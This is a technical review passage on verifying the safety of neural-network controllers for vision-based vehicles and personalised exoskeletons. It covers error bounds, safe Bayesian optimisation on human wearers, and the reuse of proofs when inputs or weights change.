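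In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (September 2026), Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett classified all 10,000 cells for the same grey-image generator, proving 6,536 safe and finding unsafe runs in the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. No controller could stop in time in nearly a third of the grid, which accounts for most of the unsafe cells. Full braking in this model slows the car by 7.93 metres per second squared, so stopping from 30 metres per second takes 57 metres.

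Akinwande and colleagues also built a colour-image generator whose only latent variable is the height of the sun, from the horizon to directly overhead, so the input set has a clear physical meaning. The proof allows the sun to jump to a different height at every step, which is more than a real car needs. So far it covers 4,677 cells. Another 3,498 are unsafe and 1,825 are undecided, nearly all of the undecided ones because the analysis has not reached them yet. The generator does not model night, rain or dirt on the lens, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects it to the camera it replaces.

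Another option is to drop the latent variables. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, trained a generator that produces exactly one image for each physical state. They tested it on a braking car and three standard control tasks, with images of 96 by 96 pixels and small convolutional controllers. Its bounds on the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than those from a generator with latent variables. For the pole on a cart, a better way of splitting the starting set cut the undecided share from 21.88 to 8.18 per cent.

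The bounds are narrower partly because the generator produces only one image per state, so the proof does not cover changes in weather or light. Geng and colleagues also compared runs that used the generator with runs that used the simulated camera. For the braking car, the two differed by an average of 4.45 per cent of the range of each state variable, measured over 20 starting states. The proof does not include a margin for this difference.

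### All starting states or a sample

The generator proofs above cover every starting state in the cells they verify. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, save computation by checking only a random sample of starting states. For each one, the verifier still covers every value of the generator's ten latent variables. If it proves V of N sampled states safe, then with confidence 1 − δ the probability that a new starting state is safe is at least

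V/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)).

They sampled 2,000 states. Even if all 2,000 proofs succeed, the formula gives only 97 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The formula is rather cautious, since the exact calculation for trial runs without failures would give 99.85 per cent from the same sample. Like other statistical guarantees, both figures assume that the sample matches actual use.

Ma and colleagues also state that, for every state and every real condition, the camera image must lie within a distance ε of some image the generator can produce. They argue that enough training data and a rich enough generator will achieve this, but they do not measure ε. They tested a simulated taxiing aircraft, a simulated lane-following car and a real model car at one-tenth scale, all with greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels. For the model car, they adapted the generator with 400 hand-labelled photographs. With so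 few, it is hard to know whether the generator can come within ε of the camera image under every lighting condition in the room, let alone every condition on a street.

### Leaving the images out

Many robots use a network to estimate their position from an image, then pass the estimate to a separate controller. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) replaces the camera and the estimating network with a bound on their combined error. If the true state is x, the controller may receive any estimate x + e with e inside the bound. The calculation starts from the unsafe states, as FaBRIC's backward analysis does, but it also allows for the worst possible sequence of errors.

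The proof includes neither the images nor the estimating network, so the images can be any size and the network can have any design. The proof also covers rain and dirt if they do not push the error past the bound, but all the difficulty now lies in choosing that bound.

In one test, a simulated rover drives through the lunar night at 1 metre per second. The analysis assumes that while the headlights are off, the rover's position error can grow by up to 0.1 metres per second along each axis and its heading error by up to 0.02 radians per second. A neural network steers the rover, and α,β-CROWN bounds the commands the network could give for all estimates within those limits. For another controller on the same task, 10,000 runs with random errors from each starting state missed many unsafe states that the worst-case calculation found, because random errors rarely all push in the harmful direction.

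### When the error leaves the bound

Their other test, a taxiing aircraft, shows that a slightly larger error bound can be enough to make a safety proof stop applying. A network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ, and the controller turns the aircraft at the rate tan(−0.013p − 0.44θ). Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on simulated runway pictures and tried bounds of different sizes. They proved that an aircraft starting on the centreline stays on the runway for 20 seconds if the bound contains 99.68 per cent of the measured errors, but the same controller is unsafe with a bound that contains 99.7 per cent.

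The proof therefore does not cover any run with an error among the remaining 0.32 per cent. If the network made one independent estimate per second, about 6 per cent of 20-second runs would contain such an error. Most of those runs would still end safely, because a single bad estimate lasts only briefly.

Lasting errors are more dangerous than brief ones. If the network always misjudges the heading by the same amount, the aircraft settles to one side of the centreline, about 34 metres away for each radian of error. A bent camera mounting that adds 2 degrees to every estimate would move the aircraft 1.2 metres to one side. If low sun caused a steady error of 17 degrees, the aircraft would head for the edge of the runway, 10 metres from the centre. The proof would still be mathematically correct, but it would no longer apply to that aircraft.

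### Measured errors and bounds that must last for years

The measurements behind these proofs come largely from simulators. In the colour braking test, Akinwande and colleagues' convolutional network misjudged the distance by 0.38 metres on average, over pictures with the sun at many heights. A larger transformer-based network averaged 0.17 metres but was much harder to verify. In ten hours of computing, the verifier proved 10 cells for it and 120 for the convolutional network. These averages do not show how much worse the error becomes in low sun. Lin and colleagues do not break down their runway errors by weather either, and they assume their rover's error rates. The simulations also leave out dirty lenses and loose mountings.

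Suppose none of the 2,487 test pictures in the braking study exceeds a proposed error bound. If the pictures were independent, the developers could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.12 per cent of future pictures would exceed it. At 20 pictures a second, that still allows about 87 violations an hour. The real evidence is weaker because the pictures come from only 50 simulated drives and neighbouring pictures look alike.

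More data would help, but it would not cover how cameras change with age. A car that drives for an hour a day takes about 260 million pictures in ten years. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one of them would break the bound, developers would need nearly 800 million independent pictures without a violation, or about 11,000 hours of driving. A hundred test cars could record that much within a month, but none of their cameras would be ten years old, so the result would not cover scratched lenses, worn mountings or later repairs.

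Measurements alone can therefore support an error bound only for a limited time, so something must renew the bound over a car's life. Lin and colleagues do this for their rover with headlights, which reset the assumed error to zero. They use the proof to calculate how long the rover can safely drive in the dark from each state, and the rover turns the headlights on before that time runs out. For a car, regular calibration and lens cleaning could renew the bound, and a detector of unfamiliar images could catch sudden changes between services.

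## How predictors and controllers adapt to one person

An exoskeleton, a powered frame that supports the wearer's limbs, can get a new user within minutes, whereas a camera takes years to age. The new user moves differently, which changes the network's inputs, and developers may also want to adapt the network to that person.

### Why one network fits some people badly

Suppose one driver starts braking 60 metres before a stop line and another starts at 30. A network trained on equal amounts of data from both, but unable to tell them apart, will minimise its squared error by predicting 45 metres, which is wrong for both. *Hierarchical Adaptable and Transferable Networks (HATN) for Driving Behavior Prediction* (2021) notes that drivers with the same goal reach it in different ways, and that people's behaviour also varies over time.

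In one test, knowing the driver improved predictions only moderately. *VISTA-DZ* (2026) predicts whether a driver will stop at a yellow light. The prediction was right in 84.1 per cent of cases when it used only the car's current movement. A few statistics about the driver's past behaviour raised this to 85.5 per cent, and a profile of the driver from a vision-language model raised it to 87.2 per cent. The profile is an extra input, so the weights can stay the same for everyone. A proof could therefore cover all drivers if its input set included every possible profile, though that set might be very large.

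Exoskeleton wearers differ in body, strength and habit. Janwani, Lerner and colleagues (2026) tested three people in *Multi-Objective Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization of a Lower-Limb Exoskeleton*. Two were most comfortable with low assistance, one of them with the device switched off. The third found strong assistance both comfortable and efficient. People also differ in how they want a robot arm to hand them an object. In Gupte, Suissa and Edan's *Optometrist's Algorithm for Personalizing Robot-Human Handovers* (2023), 30 people adjusted the arm's speed, position and effort and ended up with a wide range of settings.

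### Correcting the last layer after every movement

Cheng and colleagues update the last layer of their wrist predictor whenever the camera reports a new hand position. For one output, the prediction is θ·φ, where φ holds the outputs of the middle layer (plus a constant) and θ holds the adjustable weights. When the true value y arrives, the update is

θ_new = θ + Fφ(y − θ·φ).

The bracket is the prediction error, and F determines how much the weights change in response to it. With a single weight of 0.5 and φ = 2, the prediction is 1. If the true value is 1.4 and F is 0.1, the weight rises by 0.1 × 2 × 0.4 to 0.58. The same input would now give 1.16, which is closer to 1.4.

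The method recalculates F at every step so that recent errors count more than old ones. With the setting that worked best for the wrist data, an error loses half its influence after about 3,500 steps, or three minutes. The network therefore adapts when a person tires or changes technique, but it gradually loses its fit to that person's earlier movements.

On a public collection of walking, running and jumping recordings, adaptation cut the mean squared error from 30.3 to 5.6 square centimetres. On the assembly task beside the robot, the error fell less, from 16.4 to 12.0. Predictions still sometimes failed when the hand suddenly sped up. Each update took 0.031 seconds, less than the 0.05 seconds between camera readings. An alternative method that adjusted every weight took 0.375 seconds and was less accurate. *Adaptable Human Intention and Trajectory Prediction for Human-Robot Collaboration*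 (2019) later extended the approach so that it can adapt any layer.

*AGen* (Si, Wei and Liu, 2019) applied the last-layer rule to traffic, adapting the model separately for each vehicle. Over a 2.5-second window, it reduced the root mean squared error by 60 per cent compared with the same kind of model without adaptation. HATN adapts only the part of its network that generates the movement, because nobody can directly observe a driver's intention in real time. HATN describes this as exploiting "local over-fitting". The weights fit the last few moments very closely, but may fit badly once the driver does something else.

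Developers can also retrain a network on a longer record of one driver. *Driving Like Yourself* (2026) did this for a driving model and reports that, for most drivers, the model's output came closer to their own style.

### Fast adaptation, and a network that needs none

Retraining from scratch would need more data than a new user can supply in a few minutes. Ma, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Motion Adaptation Across Users and Tasks for Exoskeletons via Meta-Learning*, instead trained a network on recordings of 42 tasks to predict elbow movement. Their method optimizes the network's starting weights so that a small amount of further training gives good results. A new user performs the task once with the motors off, and the network is trained for five steps on that recording. The exoskeleton then follows the network's predictions.

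Five people who had never worn the device used it for three tasks. Their muscle activity fell by 37 to 54 per cent on average, depending on the task, compared with moving without help. The experiment did not test the network before adaptation, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from fitting the network to each person.

A fixed network can also work well. In *Staged Multi-Agent Training for Human-Exoskeleton Co-Adaptation*, Yuan, Wolf and colleagues (2026) trained a hip controller entirely in simulation and tested it unchanged on eight healthy adults. Walking with the device switched off took 13.1 per cent more energy than walking without it. With the controller on, walking took 19.7 per cent less energy than with it off, and 9.1 per cent less than without the device. The network has 192 neurons in its middle layers, fewer than the aircraft collision-avoidance networks that verifiers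 often check in seconds, though it has 18 inputs instead of five. Because its weights stay fixed, one proof could apply to every user whose movements stay within the range of inputs the proof covers.

### Tuning a few settings on the wearer

Many exoskeleton developers leave the network unchanged and adjust a few settings, such as the strength and timing of the assistance. The wearer tries a setting, the system records the response, and an algorithm chooses the next setting. Bayesian optimisation is a common choice. It builds a statistical model of the person's response from the trials so far, then picks settings that are predicted to work well or whose effects are still uncertain.

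Trials on people are slow. Janwani and colleagues tuned three settings in 24 trials of three minutes each, and a session with its final checks took three to four hours. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, tuned six settings in only about 20 minutes, because wearers just had to say which of two combinations they preferred. After 20 comparisons, the five participants chose the tuned combination over a random one 90.7 per cent of the time. Energy use was 14.5 to 15.4 per cent lower than in unassisted walking, but only two or three people took part in those tests. Comparing with unassisted walking also doesn't separate the benefit of tuning from the benefit of any reasonable assistance.

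*Human-in-the-loop Optimisation in Robot-assisted Gait Training* (Christou, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared individually tuned exoskeleton stiffness with a standard setting. Six healthy people tried 70 stiffness settings over two days while following a prescribed leg movement. The algorithm settled on different values for each person, but these brought no measurable benefit over the standard stiffness. With only six people and three-minute tests, the study could easily have missed a small effect. Even so, the evidence for tuning exoskeletons to individuals is weaker than that for adaptive predictors, which clearly outperformed the same networks without adaptation.

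### When the weights leave the proof

The wrist predictor changes its weights about 20 times a second, so a proof about the original network stops applying almost as soon as the person starts to move. For example, an update to the two-neuron network y = ReLU(−2x) + ReLU(x), whose output must not exceed 12, might multiply the first neuron's contribution by 1.25. The output at x = −5 would then rise from 10 to 12.5 and break the limit. With a factor of 1.1 it would reach 11, which is still safe, but developers would need a new proof to know that, either after the update or in advance for a range of weights.

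The elbow network changes only before the motors start, which leaves time to check it. A controller can be even easier to verify if only a few settings change. In the device that Janwani and colleagues used, a fixed network estimates the torque of the wearer's own joint, and the exoskeleton adds up to 30 per cent of that estimate after a delay. If a verifier proved that the estimate never exceeds 100 newton-metres, the added torque could never exceed 30 newton-metres, whichever setting the wearer chose. The exoskeleton could still push at the wrong time.

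### The person adapts as well

Assistance changes how a wearer walks, which changes the controller's inputs. In the trials by Yuan and colleagues, assistance markedly increased how far the hips moved, and the network's inputs include hip angles. An input set based on recordings of people walking without the device could therefore be too small, even if the network has not changed.

The two reactions can reinforce each other. Suppose a wearer's hip turns at up to 2 radians per second without help. The controller adds 4 newton-metres of torque for each radian per second of hip speed, and each newton-metre makes the hip turn 0.1 radians per second faster. The peak speed ω then settles where ω = 2 + 0.4ω, at about 3.3 radians per second. A proof that covers speeds up to 3, which is 50 per cent above the unassisted peak, no longer applies. If an update raises the controller's response from 4 to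 6 newton-metres for each radian per second, the peak speed settles at 5.

A closed-loop proof would therefore need a model of the person's reactions as well as of the machine. Yuan and colleagues trained their controller with a simulated person who was also learning. They first taught the simulated person to walk with the extra weight, then trained the controller with that person's behaviour fixed, and finally let both adapt together. This order helped because simultaneous learning from the start can produce oscillating torques. However, training with one simulated person does not establish limits on how real people will behave.

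Such limits would be hard to establish. According to *Identifying the Key Biomechanical Features of Movement Adaptation during Exoskeleton-Assisted Locomotion* (2026), researchers do not yet understand well how people adapt to an exoskeleton or where the process ends, and group averages hide individual strategies. *Model-based optimisation for the personalisation of robot-assisted gait training* (2025), which tested 18 healthy participants, found that people also vary from one attempt to the next. In the study by Janwani and colleagues, the wearer with different preferences was also the only one who had used the device before, so a beginner's best setting may change with practice.

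### Limits that belong to one person

The allowed outputs can also differ from person to person. A proof that an elbow exoskeleton never commands an angle outside 0 to 140 degrees does not ensure safety for someone whose injured elbow can only move between 30 and 120 degrees. A small program that runs after the network can enforce limits on a command by replacing any angle below 30 with 30 and any above 120 with 120. This works whatever the network's weights are, provided that the limits are right and the motor follows the command.

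Current devices often use the same limit for everyone. A mechanical stop restricts the elbow exoskeleton's movement. *XoNav* (Sarkar, Sen and Arora, 2026) sets one maximum stiffness for a hip exoskeleton that guides blindfolded people by resisting or nudging their legs. Other devices need more individual limits. According to *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, slightly too much current in the wrong part of the brain can start a seizure. The safe range differs between patients, and the limit for one setting can depend on the others. For example, a current that is safe at a low frequency may be harmful at a high one.

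### Keeping trials on a person safe

If the limit is known, the tuning program can reject dangerous settings before anyone feels them. Sarkar and colleagues tuned two levels of resistance, one for "slow down" and a firmer one for "stop". They recorded any proposed stiffness above 200 newton-metres per radian as a failure without a trial, which ruled out about 39 per cent of the search range. The ten participants, all healthy men, ended with "stop" settings of 72 to 105. Liu and colleagues similarly kept their search within a range they had set by hand.

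If the limit is unknown, the program has to approach it cautiously. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) describes a method of this type, an extension of an algorithm called SafeOpt. It starts from settings already known to be safe. For every other setting x, it predicts a safety measure μ(x) and the uncertainty σ(x) of that prediction, and it tries the setting only if

μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ h,

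where h is the lowest acceptable value and β sets the degree of caution. Each safe trial reduces the uncertainty nearby, so the permitted region can grow.

Doctors have used safe Bayesian optimization to choose patterns of electrical stimulation for people with spinal cord injuries. In *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018), the algorithm tried no unsafe pattern, and after 300 to 400 trials the physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) reports a later experiment with one patient. After 132 initial trials, the algorithm chose 441 of 504 settings, while therapists supervised and limited the electrode patterns to clinically reasonable ones. Each stimulation lasted 0.8 seconds, but 400 three-minute walking trials would take 20 hours, and the wearer's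 response would probably change during that time.

### How smoothly a person responds

Trials can show that an untested setting is safe only if we assume a limit on how quickly the response can change between settings. SafeOpt relies on a bound on the overall size and roughness of the response. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive this bound from what they know about a machine. They also say that, as far as they know, all earlier implementations replaced the theoretically justified value of β with a rule of thumb, often 2, which removes the safety guarantee. In their numerical experiments, a wrong bound led to significant safety violations.

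Their alternative, LoSBO, uses a Lipschitz constant L, which is the most that the safety measure can change per unit of the setting. If a trial at x gave the value y, with a measurement error of at most E, the program may try x′ when

y − E − L|x′ − x| ≥ h.

Suppose a therapist wants to keep the force on a knee below a personal limit. At a stiffness of 20, the measured force is 10 newtons below the limit, with an error of at most 1 newton. Assuming each unit of stiffness adds at most 0.5 newtons, the rule permits settings up to 38. If each unit actually adds 2 newtons for this person, the force could reach the limit at 24.5.

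For a force, physics or a good simulation may supply L. For pain or loss of balance, any value is much harder to justify because the response may change abruptly. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) describes Lipschitz constants as about as difficult to estimate as the bound in SafeOpt, and presents a way to estimate that bound from data with a statistical guarantee. The method still requires assumptions about the response, because trials at gentle settings alone cannot rule out a sudden change at stronger ones.

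These rules also assume that the person stays the same. Janwani and colleagues point out that standard Bayesian optimisation does not account for adaptation, fatigue or changing preferences. A therapist could allow for fatigue by subtracting more from each measured margin as it ages. If the knee's margin can shrink by 3 newtons an hour, a measurement from an hour ago permits settings only up to 32 instead of 38. After more than three hours, it permits no settings, including the one at which the therapist took it, so the therapist has to measure again.

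## Repeating the proof during operation

A robot can renew an expired safety proof by repeating it at every time step, as Wei and Liu propose, but the calculation may take too long. In their experiments, splitting the input set and bounding the outputs for each part took up to 99.4 per cent of the computation.

A camera image or a set of weights usually changes only a little from one step to the next. The program therefore stores the final parts of the split, called branches, with the output bounds for each. At the next step, it checks each branch. If neither the branch nor the network has changed, the old bounds still hold. The program also keeps the old result if the change is smaller than a margin it has already proved safe. It recomputes the bounds only for the remaining branches.

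### When the inputs move

In the two-neuron example y = ReLU(−2x) + ReLU(x), the inputs run from −5 to 3 and the outputs must stay between −2 and 12. Splitting the input range at −1 completed the proof by bounding the outputs between 2 and 10 on the left branch and between 0 and 5 on the right. Suppose a sensor then drifts and the inputs can go as low as −6.

A verifier that starts from scratch would try to bound the whole range, fail, split it and bound both parts, while one that keeps the old split skips the failed attempt. The right branch is unchanged, so it needs no new calculation. The left branch now runs from −6 to −1, and a single calculation gives outputs of 2 to 12, just within the limit.

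Reusing a proof saves more calculations when the proof is larger. A verifier that reaches 250 branches by repeated halving makes 249 failed attempts and 250 successful ones. Keeping the branches therefore avoids about half of the calculations, even if every branch has changed, and the time spent choosing where to split. The old branches may become less suitable as the inputs change, so Wei and Liu's program builds new ones when the verified share falls below a threshold.

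The program can also prove slightly more than it currently needs. When it bounds the left branch, it can widen the branch by 1 on each side, to the range from −6 to 0, which gives outputs between 0 and 12. When the inputs later reach −6, the program only has to confirm that the new branch lies inside the widened one. But widening by 1.1 would give an upper bound of 12.3, and the proof would fail even though the original branch is safe.

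### The Lipschitz margin

The Lipschitz constant L, here the most a network's output can change per unit change in its input, also gives a margin. For the two-neuron network, L is 2 because the slope is −2 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. The output on the left branch reaches 10, which is 2 below the limit. Moving an input by 1 can raise the output by at most 2, so the branch can safely grow by 1.

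Most networks have several outputs, which together form a vector y. Each limit on them can take the form c·y ≤ d, where c says how much each output counts. Let Δ be the greatest distance from any new input to the nearest old one. The earlier proof still covers the branch if

Δ ≤ min (d − c·y)/(‖c‖L),

where the minimum runs over all the limits and over every y in the computed reachable set of the branch. The verifier works out d − c·y anyway when it checks the limits, so the margin takes almost no extra time. Calculating L is slower, but developers can do it once before deployment if the weights stay fixed.

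The margin can be far too cautious. On the right branch, where outputs run from 0 to 5, the formula gives a margin of 3.5 for the upper limit but only 1 for the lower limit of −2, so it lets the inputs grow only from 3 to 4. But the network can't output a negative number, and its inputs could safely grow to 12.

Large networks make this worse, because L tends to rise with the number and width of the layers. Cheng and Yan use the same kind of margin. In their example, L is 100, the outputs reach 8 and the limit is 10, so the inputs may move by only (10 − 8)/100 = 0.02.

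### When the weights move

After a weight update, the old branches still divide the input set correctly, but the program has to bound the network again on each one. Wei and Liu avoid most of this work by replacing each weight with a range of weights. They call the result an interval neural network.

In the example, the weight −2 might become a range from −2.1 to −1.9. On the old inputs, the outputs would lie between 1.9 and 10.5 on the left branch and between 0 and 5.1 on the right. One proof therefore covers every weight in the range. If an update changes the weight to −2.1, the program only has to confirm that the new value is still in the range. If an update moves the weight outside the range, the program builds a new range around the current weight. A wider range needs replacing less often but loosens the bounds on the output. If the range extended to −2.5, the output could reach 12.5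 and the proof would fail.

Some networks, such as the wrist predictor, adapt only their last layer. For these networks, the program can store the bounds on the neurons just before the last layer and start each repeated proof from those bounds. In the two-neuron network, the last layer adds the two neurons. If an update multiplies the first neuron's contribution by 1.1, the stored range of 2 to 10 on the left branch becomes 2.2 to 11, which is still safe, and the program doesn't need to recompute the earlier layer's bounds.

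### When inputs and weights move together

These margins hold for one change at a time. Extending the inputs to −6 with the old weight gives an output of at most 12. Changing the weight to −2.1 on the old inputs gives at most 10.5. Each change is safe alone, but together they give −2.1 × −6 = 12.6, which exceeds the limit.

The proof left 2 units between the highest output, 10, and the limit, 12, and the new inputs take up both. The new weight adds another 0.5 on the old inputs and a further 0.1 on the added ones. A Lipschitz margin calculated before the update is also out of date, because L has risen from 2 to 2.1 and the highest output on the old inputs has risen from 10 to 10.5. The margin is now 1.5/2.1, or about 0.71, so the inputs can go down only to about −5.71.

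Wei and Liu test changing inputs and changing weights separately, but both change at once when a person gets tired while a network adapts to them. Proving safety in that case takes a single calculation that covers both ranges. For example, inputs down to −5.7 and weights down to −2.1 give at most 11.97, so every combination within those ranges is safe. Each range has to be narrower than it could be on its own because both use up the same safety margin.

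Cheng and Yan also cover both changes together, by reusing the old proof's bounds for each layer. The old proof shows that the inputs lead to values within the first layer's bounds, that any values within those bounds lead to values within the second layer's bounds, and so on to the allowed outputs. The verifier checks each layer of the new network separately. The whole proof holds again if the first layer maps the enlarged input set into its old bounds and each later layer maps the previous layer's old bounds into its own.

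In the two-neuron network, the stored bound for the first neuron on the left branch might be 12. With a weight of −2.1 and inputs down to −5.5, the neuron reaches 11.55, so the check succeeds. If inputs go down to −6, the neuron reaches 12.6, which exceeds the bound, so the check correctly fails.

Each check involves only one layer, so several processors can run the checks at the same time. If one layer exceeds its old bounds, the verifier computes new bounds for the layers that follow until the new bounds fit inside the old ones. In the worst case they never do, and the verifier has to prove everything from scratch.

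Cheng and Yan tested this on a one-tenth-scale car that follows a track by camera. They verified only the layers after the convolutional layers, which process the image. Their input set was the range of values that entered the verified layers on the training images, plus a buffer. This avoids describing all possible images, and a monitor on the car can immediately detect when a value leaves the range. They then enlarged the range and repeated the proof.

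For enlarged input sets, the new proof took 0.16 to 5.27 per cent of the original time. For new weights it took 4.19 to 37.52 per cent, counting only the slowest of the checks that can run in parallel. The largest figure comes from a network that was already quick to verify. Cheng and Yan report only these ratios, so we can't tell whether any check would be fast enough to run while the car is moving.

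### The motion-prediction experiment

Wei and Liu tested their methods on a network that predicts a person's next three velocities from the last three. The network had four layers, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, and the proof used 250 branches. The test ran for 100 steps with the specification described at the start, which limits predicted velocities to 5 and changes between them to 10.

To simulate moving inputs, they raised the limit on one component of the latest velocity from 0.9 to 1 in steps of 0.001. To simulate adaptation, they trained the network a little at each step, which changed the weights by at most about 0.0005. The ranges in the interval network were five times the largest change in one step.

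| What changed | What the program reused | Average time | Verified share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | nothing | 11.234 s | 99.93% |
| Inputs | branches | 2.439 s | 100.0% |
| Inputs | branches, Lipschitz margin | 1.443 s | 100.0% |
| Inputs | branches, widened sets | 1.326 s | 97.06% |
| Inputs | branches, Lipschitz margin, widened sets | 0.954 s | 97.01% |
| All weights | nothing | 11.55 s | 93.70% |
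| All weights | branches | 3.904 s | 93.67% |
| All weights | branches, weight ranges | 0.434 s | 93.14% |
| Last layer | nothing | 11.402 s | 94.38% |
| Last layer | branches | 3.944 s | 93.69% |
| Last layer | branches, weight ranges | 0.375 s | 93.67% |
| Last layer | branches, stored layer bounds | 0.469 s | 93.69% |
| Last layer | branches, weight ranges, stored layer bounds | 0.121 s | 93.67% |

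The best combinations were about 12 times faster for moving inputs, 27 times faster for updates to all weights and 94 times faster for updates to the last layer. These gains depend on the inputs and weights changing slowly. When Wei and Liu made them change up to five times as fast, the methods that rely on margins became less effective. Reusing branches also helped less when the inputs moved quickly. The Lipschitz margin and the widened sets helped less in larger networks, and the weight ranges helped less in deeper ones.

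The loose output limits probably also help, because inputs stay below 1 while predicted velocities may reach 5, which leaves plenty of room for margins. A limit tight enough to rule out misleading forecasts would leave less room.

In the tests with changing weights, reuse made the check faster, but the program found no proof for 6 to 7 per cent of the input set, with or without reuse. Wei and Liu require a complete proof before each use, which would have kept the robot from using the predictor in these tests.

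### Seconds per step or per run

A robot that issues commands ten times a second has a control period of 0.1 seconds. Wei and Liu do not specify what the "average computation time" in the experiment refers to, so it is unclear whether the methods are fast enough for such a robot.

If the reported figure is the time for one step, even the best results are too slow. The check takes 0.954 seconds for moving inputs (almost ten control periods) and 0.434 seconds for updates to all weights (more than four). Updates to the last layer take 0.121 seconds, slightly too long. If the figure is the time for a whole run of 100 steps, the best methods need between 0.001 and 0.01 seconds per step and easily meet the deadline. Even a proof from scratch would take only about 0.11 seconds.

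An average over 100 steps would normally mean time per step, but Wei and Liu describe the accelerated checks as reaching a "real-time level", which fits time per run better. The experiment supports the claim that reuse saves a lot of computation, but not that a robot can finish every check on time.

An average also does not show the slowest steps, which are the ones that miss deadlines. With weight ranges, most steps need only a quick comparison, but occasionally a step has to bound all 250 branches again. That step should take about as long as an ordinary step with reused branches, which averaged 3.904 seconds. Since the overall average was 0.434 seconds, roughly one step in nine must have been slow. If the figures are per step, the robot would occasionally wait for 39 control periods.

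Newer hardware may change this, since 250 branches are few for a current verifier running on a graphics processor. A robot with such a processor might be able to repeat the whole calculation at every step and omit some of the margins.

### Preparing the next margin in the background

Wei and Liu suggest computing the next margin while the current one still holds. Suppose the weights, changing at their fastest rate, can use up a margin in 0.5 seconds, and computing a new margin takes 0.3 seconds. The new margin is based on the weights at the start of the calculation, so 0.3 of its 0.5 seconds have passed by the time it is ready. That leaves 0.2 seconds of use, so the robot has to start a new calculation at least every 0.2 seconds. Two processors taking turns can start calculations that often.

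If a margin lasts M seconds and takes T seconds to compute, the robot needs at least T/(M − T) processors, rounded up. If a margin takes as long to compute as it lasts, it expires before it can be used, and adding processors helps only if they share the work on a single margin. In the formula in Wei and Liu's appendix, the number of processors increases with M, which can't be right and doesn't follow from their proof.

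The ranges in the experiment last for at least five steps, or half a second at ten steps a second. Computing a new set of ranges in the background can't keep up if each set takes 3.9 seconds, but a single processor is enough if it takes 0.039 seconds.

The calculation also requires a limit on how fast the inputs or weights can change. Developers can enforce this limit for weights by capping the size of each update, but for inputs they have to rely on what they know about the sensor and its surroundings.

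### A dimming image

Wei and Liu also tested an image classifier on a picture that gradually darkens. Every pixel becomes darker by 1/256 of the full brightness range at each step. The classifier had to give the right answer even if each pixel also changed by up to 2/256 in either direction.

Only branch reuse was possible in this test, and it cut the average time from 64.0 to 36.9 seconds. The gain is smaller than in the motion-prediction experiment, probably in part because dimming shifts the range of every pixel, so every branch changes and the program has to bound them all again.

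The Lipschitz margin and the widened sets did not help because both start from a branch that the verifier has already proved safe. The classifier was not robust enough for such a proof on some branches, where the verifier easily found permitted changes that led to a wrong answer. Wei and Liu note that it is hard to train a network to withstand such large changes in brightness.

In a separate image test, they changed the classifier's weights instead. Reusing branches cut the time from 74.8 to 24.3 seconds, and adding weight ranges cut it to 7.8 seconds, so reuse saves time on images too. But the test did not prove the classifier safe at any step, so a robot that depended on it would have had to stop.

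### What later verifiers reuse

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) presents IVAN, which stores the tree of cases made by splitting neurons into on and off, then reuses it for an updated network with the same arrangement of neurons. In one example, the verifier made four splits and had to bound nine cases, including the four that failed and were split. For the updated network, starting from the five final cases takes only five calculations if the same splits still work. IVAN can also change the order of the splits.

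Another verifier, described in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026), stores each combination of on and off neurons that it finds cannot lead to a forbidden output. It skips these combinations, called conflicts, in later proofs. This made verification up to 1.9 times as fast.

Suppose a verifier checks the two-neuron network for inputs from −6.5 to 3. If the first neuron is off, x is zero or positive and the output cannot exceed 3, so the verifier records that case as harmless. It then finds an output of 13 at x = −6.5, and the proof fails. When it tries again with inputs from −6 to 3, it can skip the recorded case and check only negative inputs, where the output stays within 12.

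Reusing learned conflicts is valid only if the weights are the same and the new problem adds no inputs or forbidden outputs. A weight update or a wider input set can make a harmless case dangerous. The restriction is severe for a robot, because a complete proof would already cover the narrower problem. Learned conflicts are useful when the earlier attempt failed or ran out of time, so they could speed up the search for the largest input set that a robot can prove safe. Elsaleh and colleagues tested a similar search for the largest region around an input in which the network's answer stays the same.

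### When reuse makes verification slower

Reuse also adds overhead, since the verifier has to store old results and compare them with the new problem. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied when this overhead exceeds the savings. They looked at templates, which are ranges of values at some layer inside the network that a verifier has proved to lead to the right answer. If the values in a new problem fall inside a template, the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

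For a network with seven layers that take equal time to verify and a template after layer 2, each match saves five sevenths of the work. If 60 per cent of new problems match, verification becomes 1.75 times as fast, not counting the time spent building and checking the template. If none match, the template only adds that time.

Whether problems match depends largely on which neurons can switch between on and off. A template has to allow for every such neuron in all the problems it covers, and each one loosens the bounds. If different problems involve different neurons, a template that covers them all may be too loose to prove anything. Templates also generally matched more often in networks trained for verification, and for some ordinarily trained image classifiers they never matched.

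Das and colleagues built a tool, FastCert, that tests templates on 200 sample problems per image to determine where, if anywhere, to use them. Each image produced 75,000 verification problems. FastCert was on average 1.13 times as fast as an earlier method that always used templates at fixed layers, and it was faster in 46 of 48 comparisons. Where templates were useless, the earlier method slowed verification by 10.1 per cent on average, and FastCert by 1.6 per cent.

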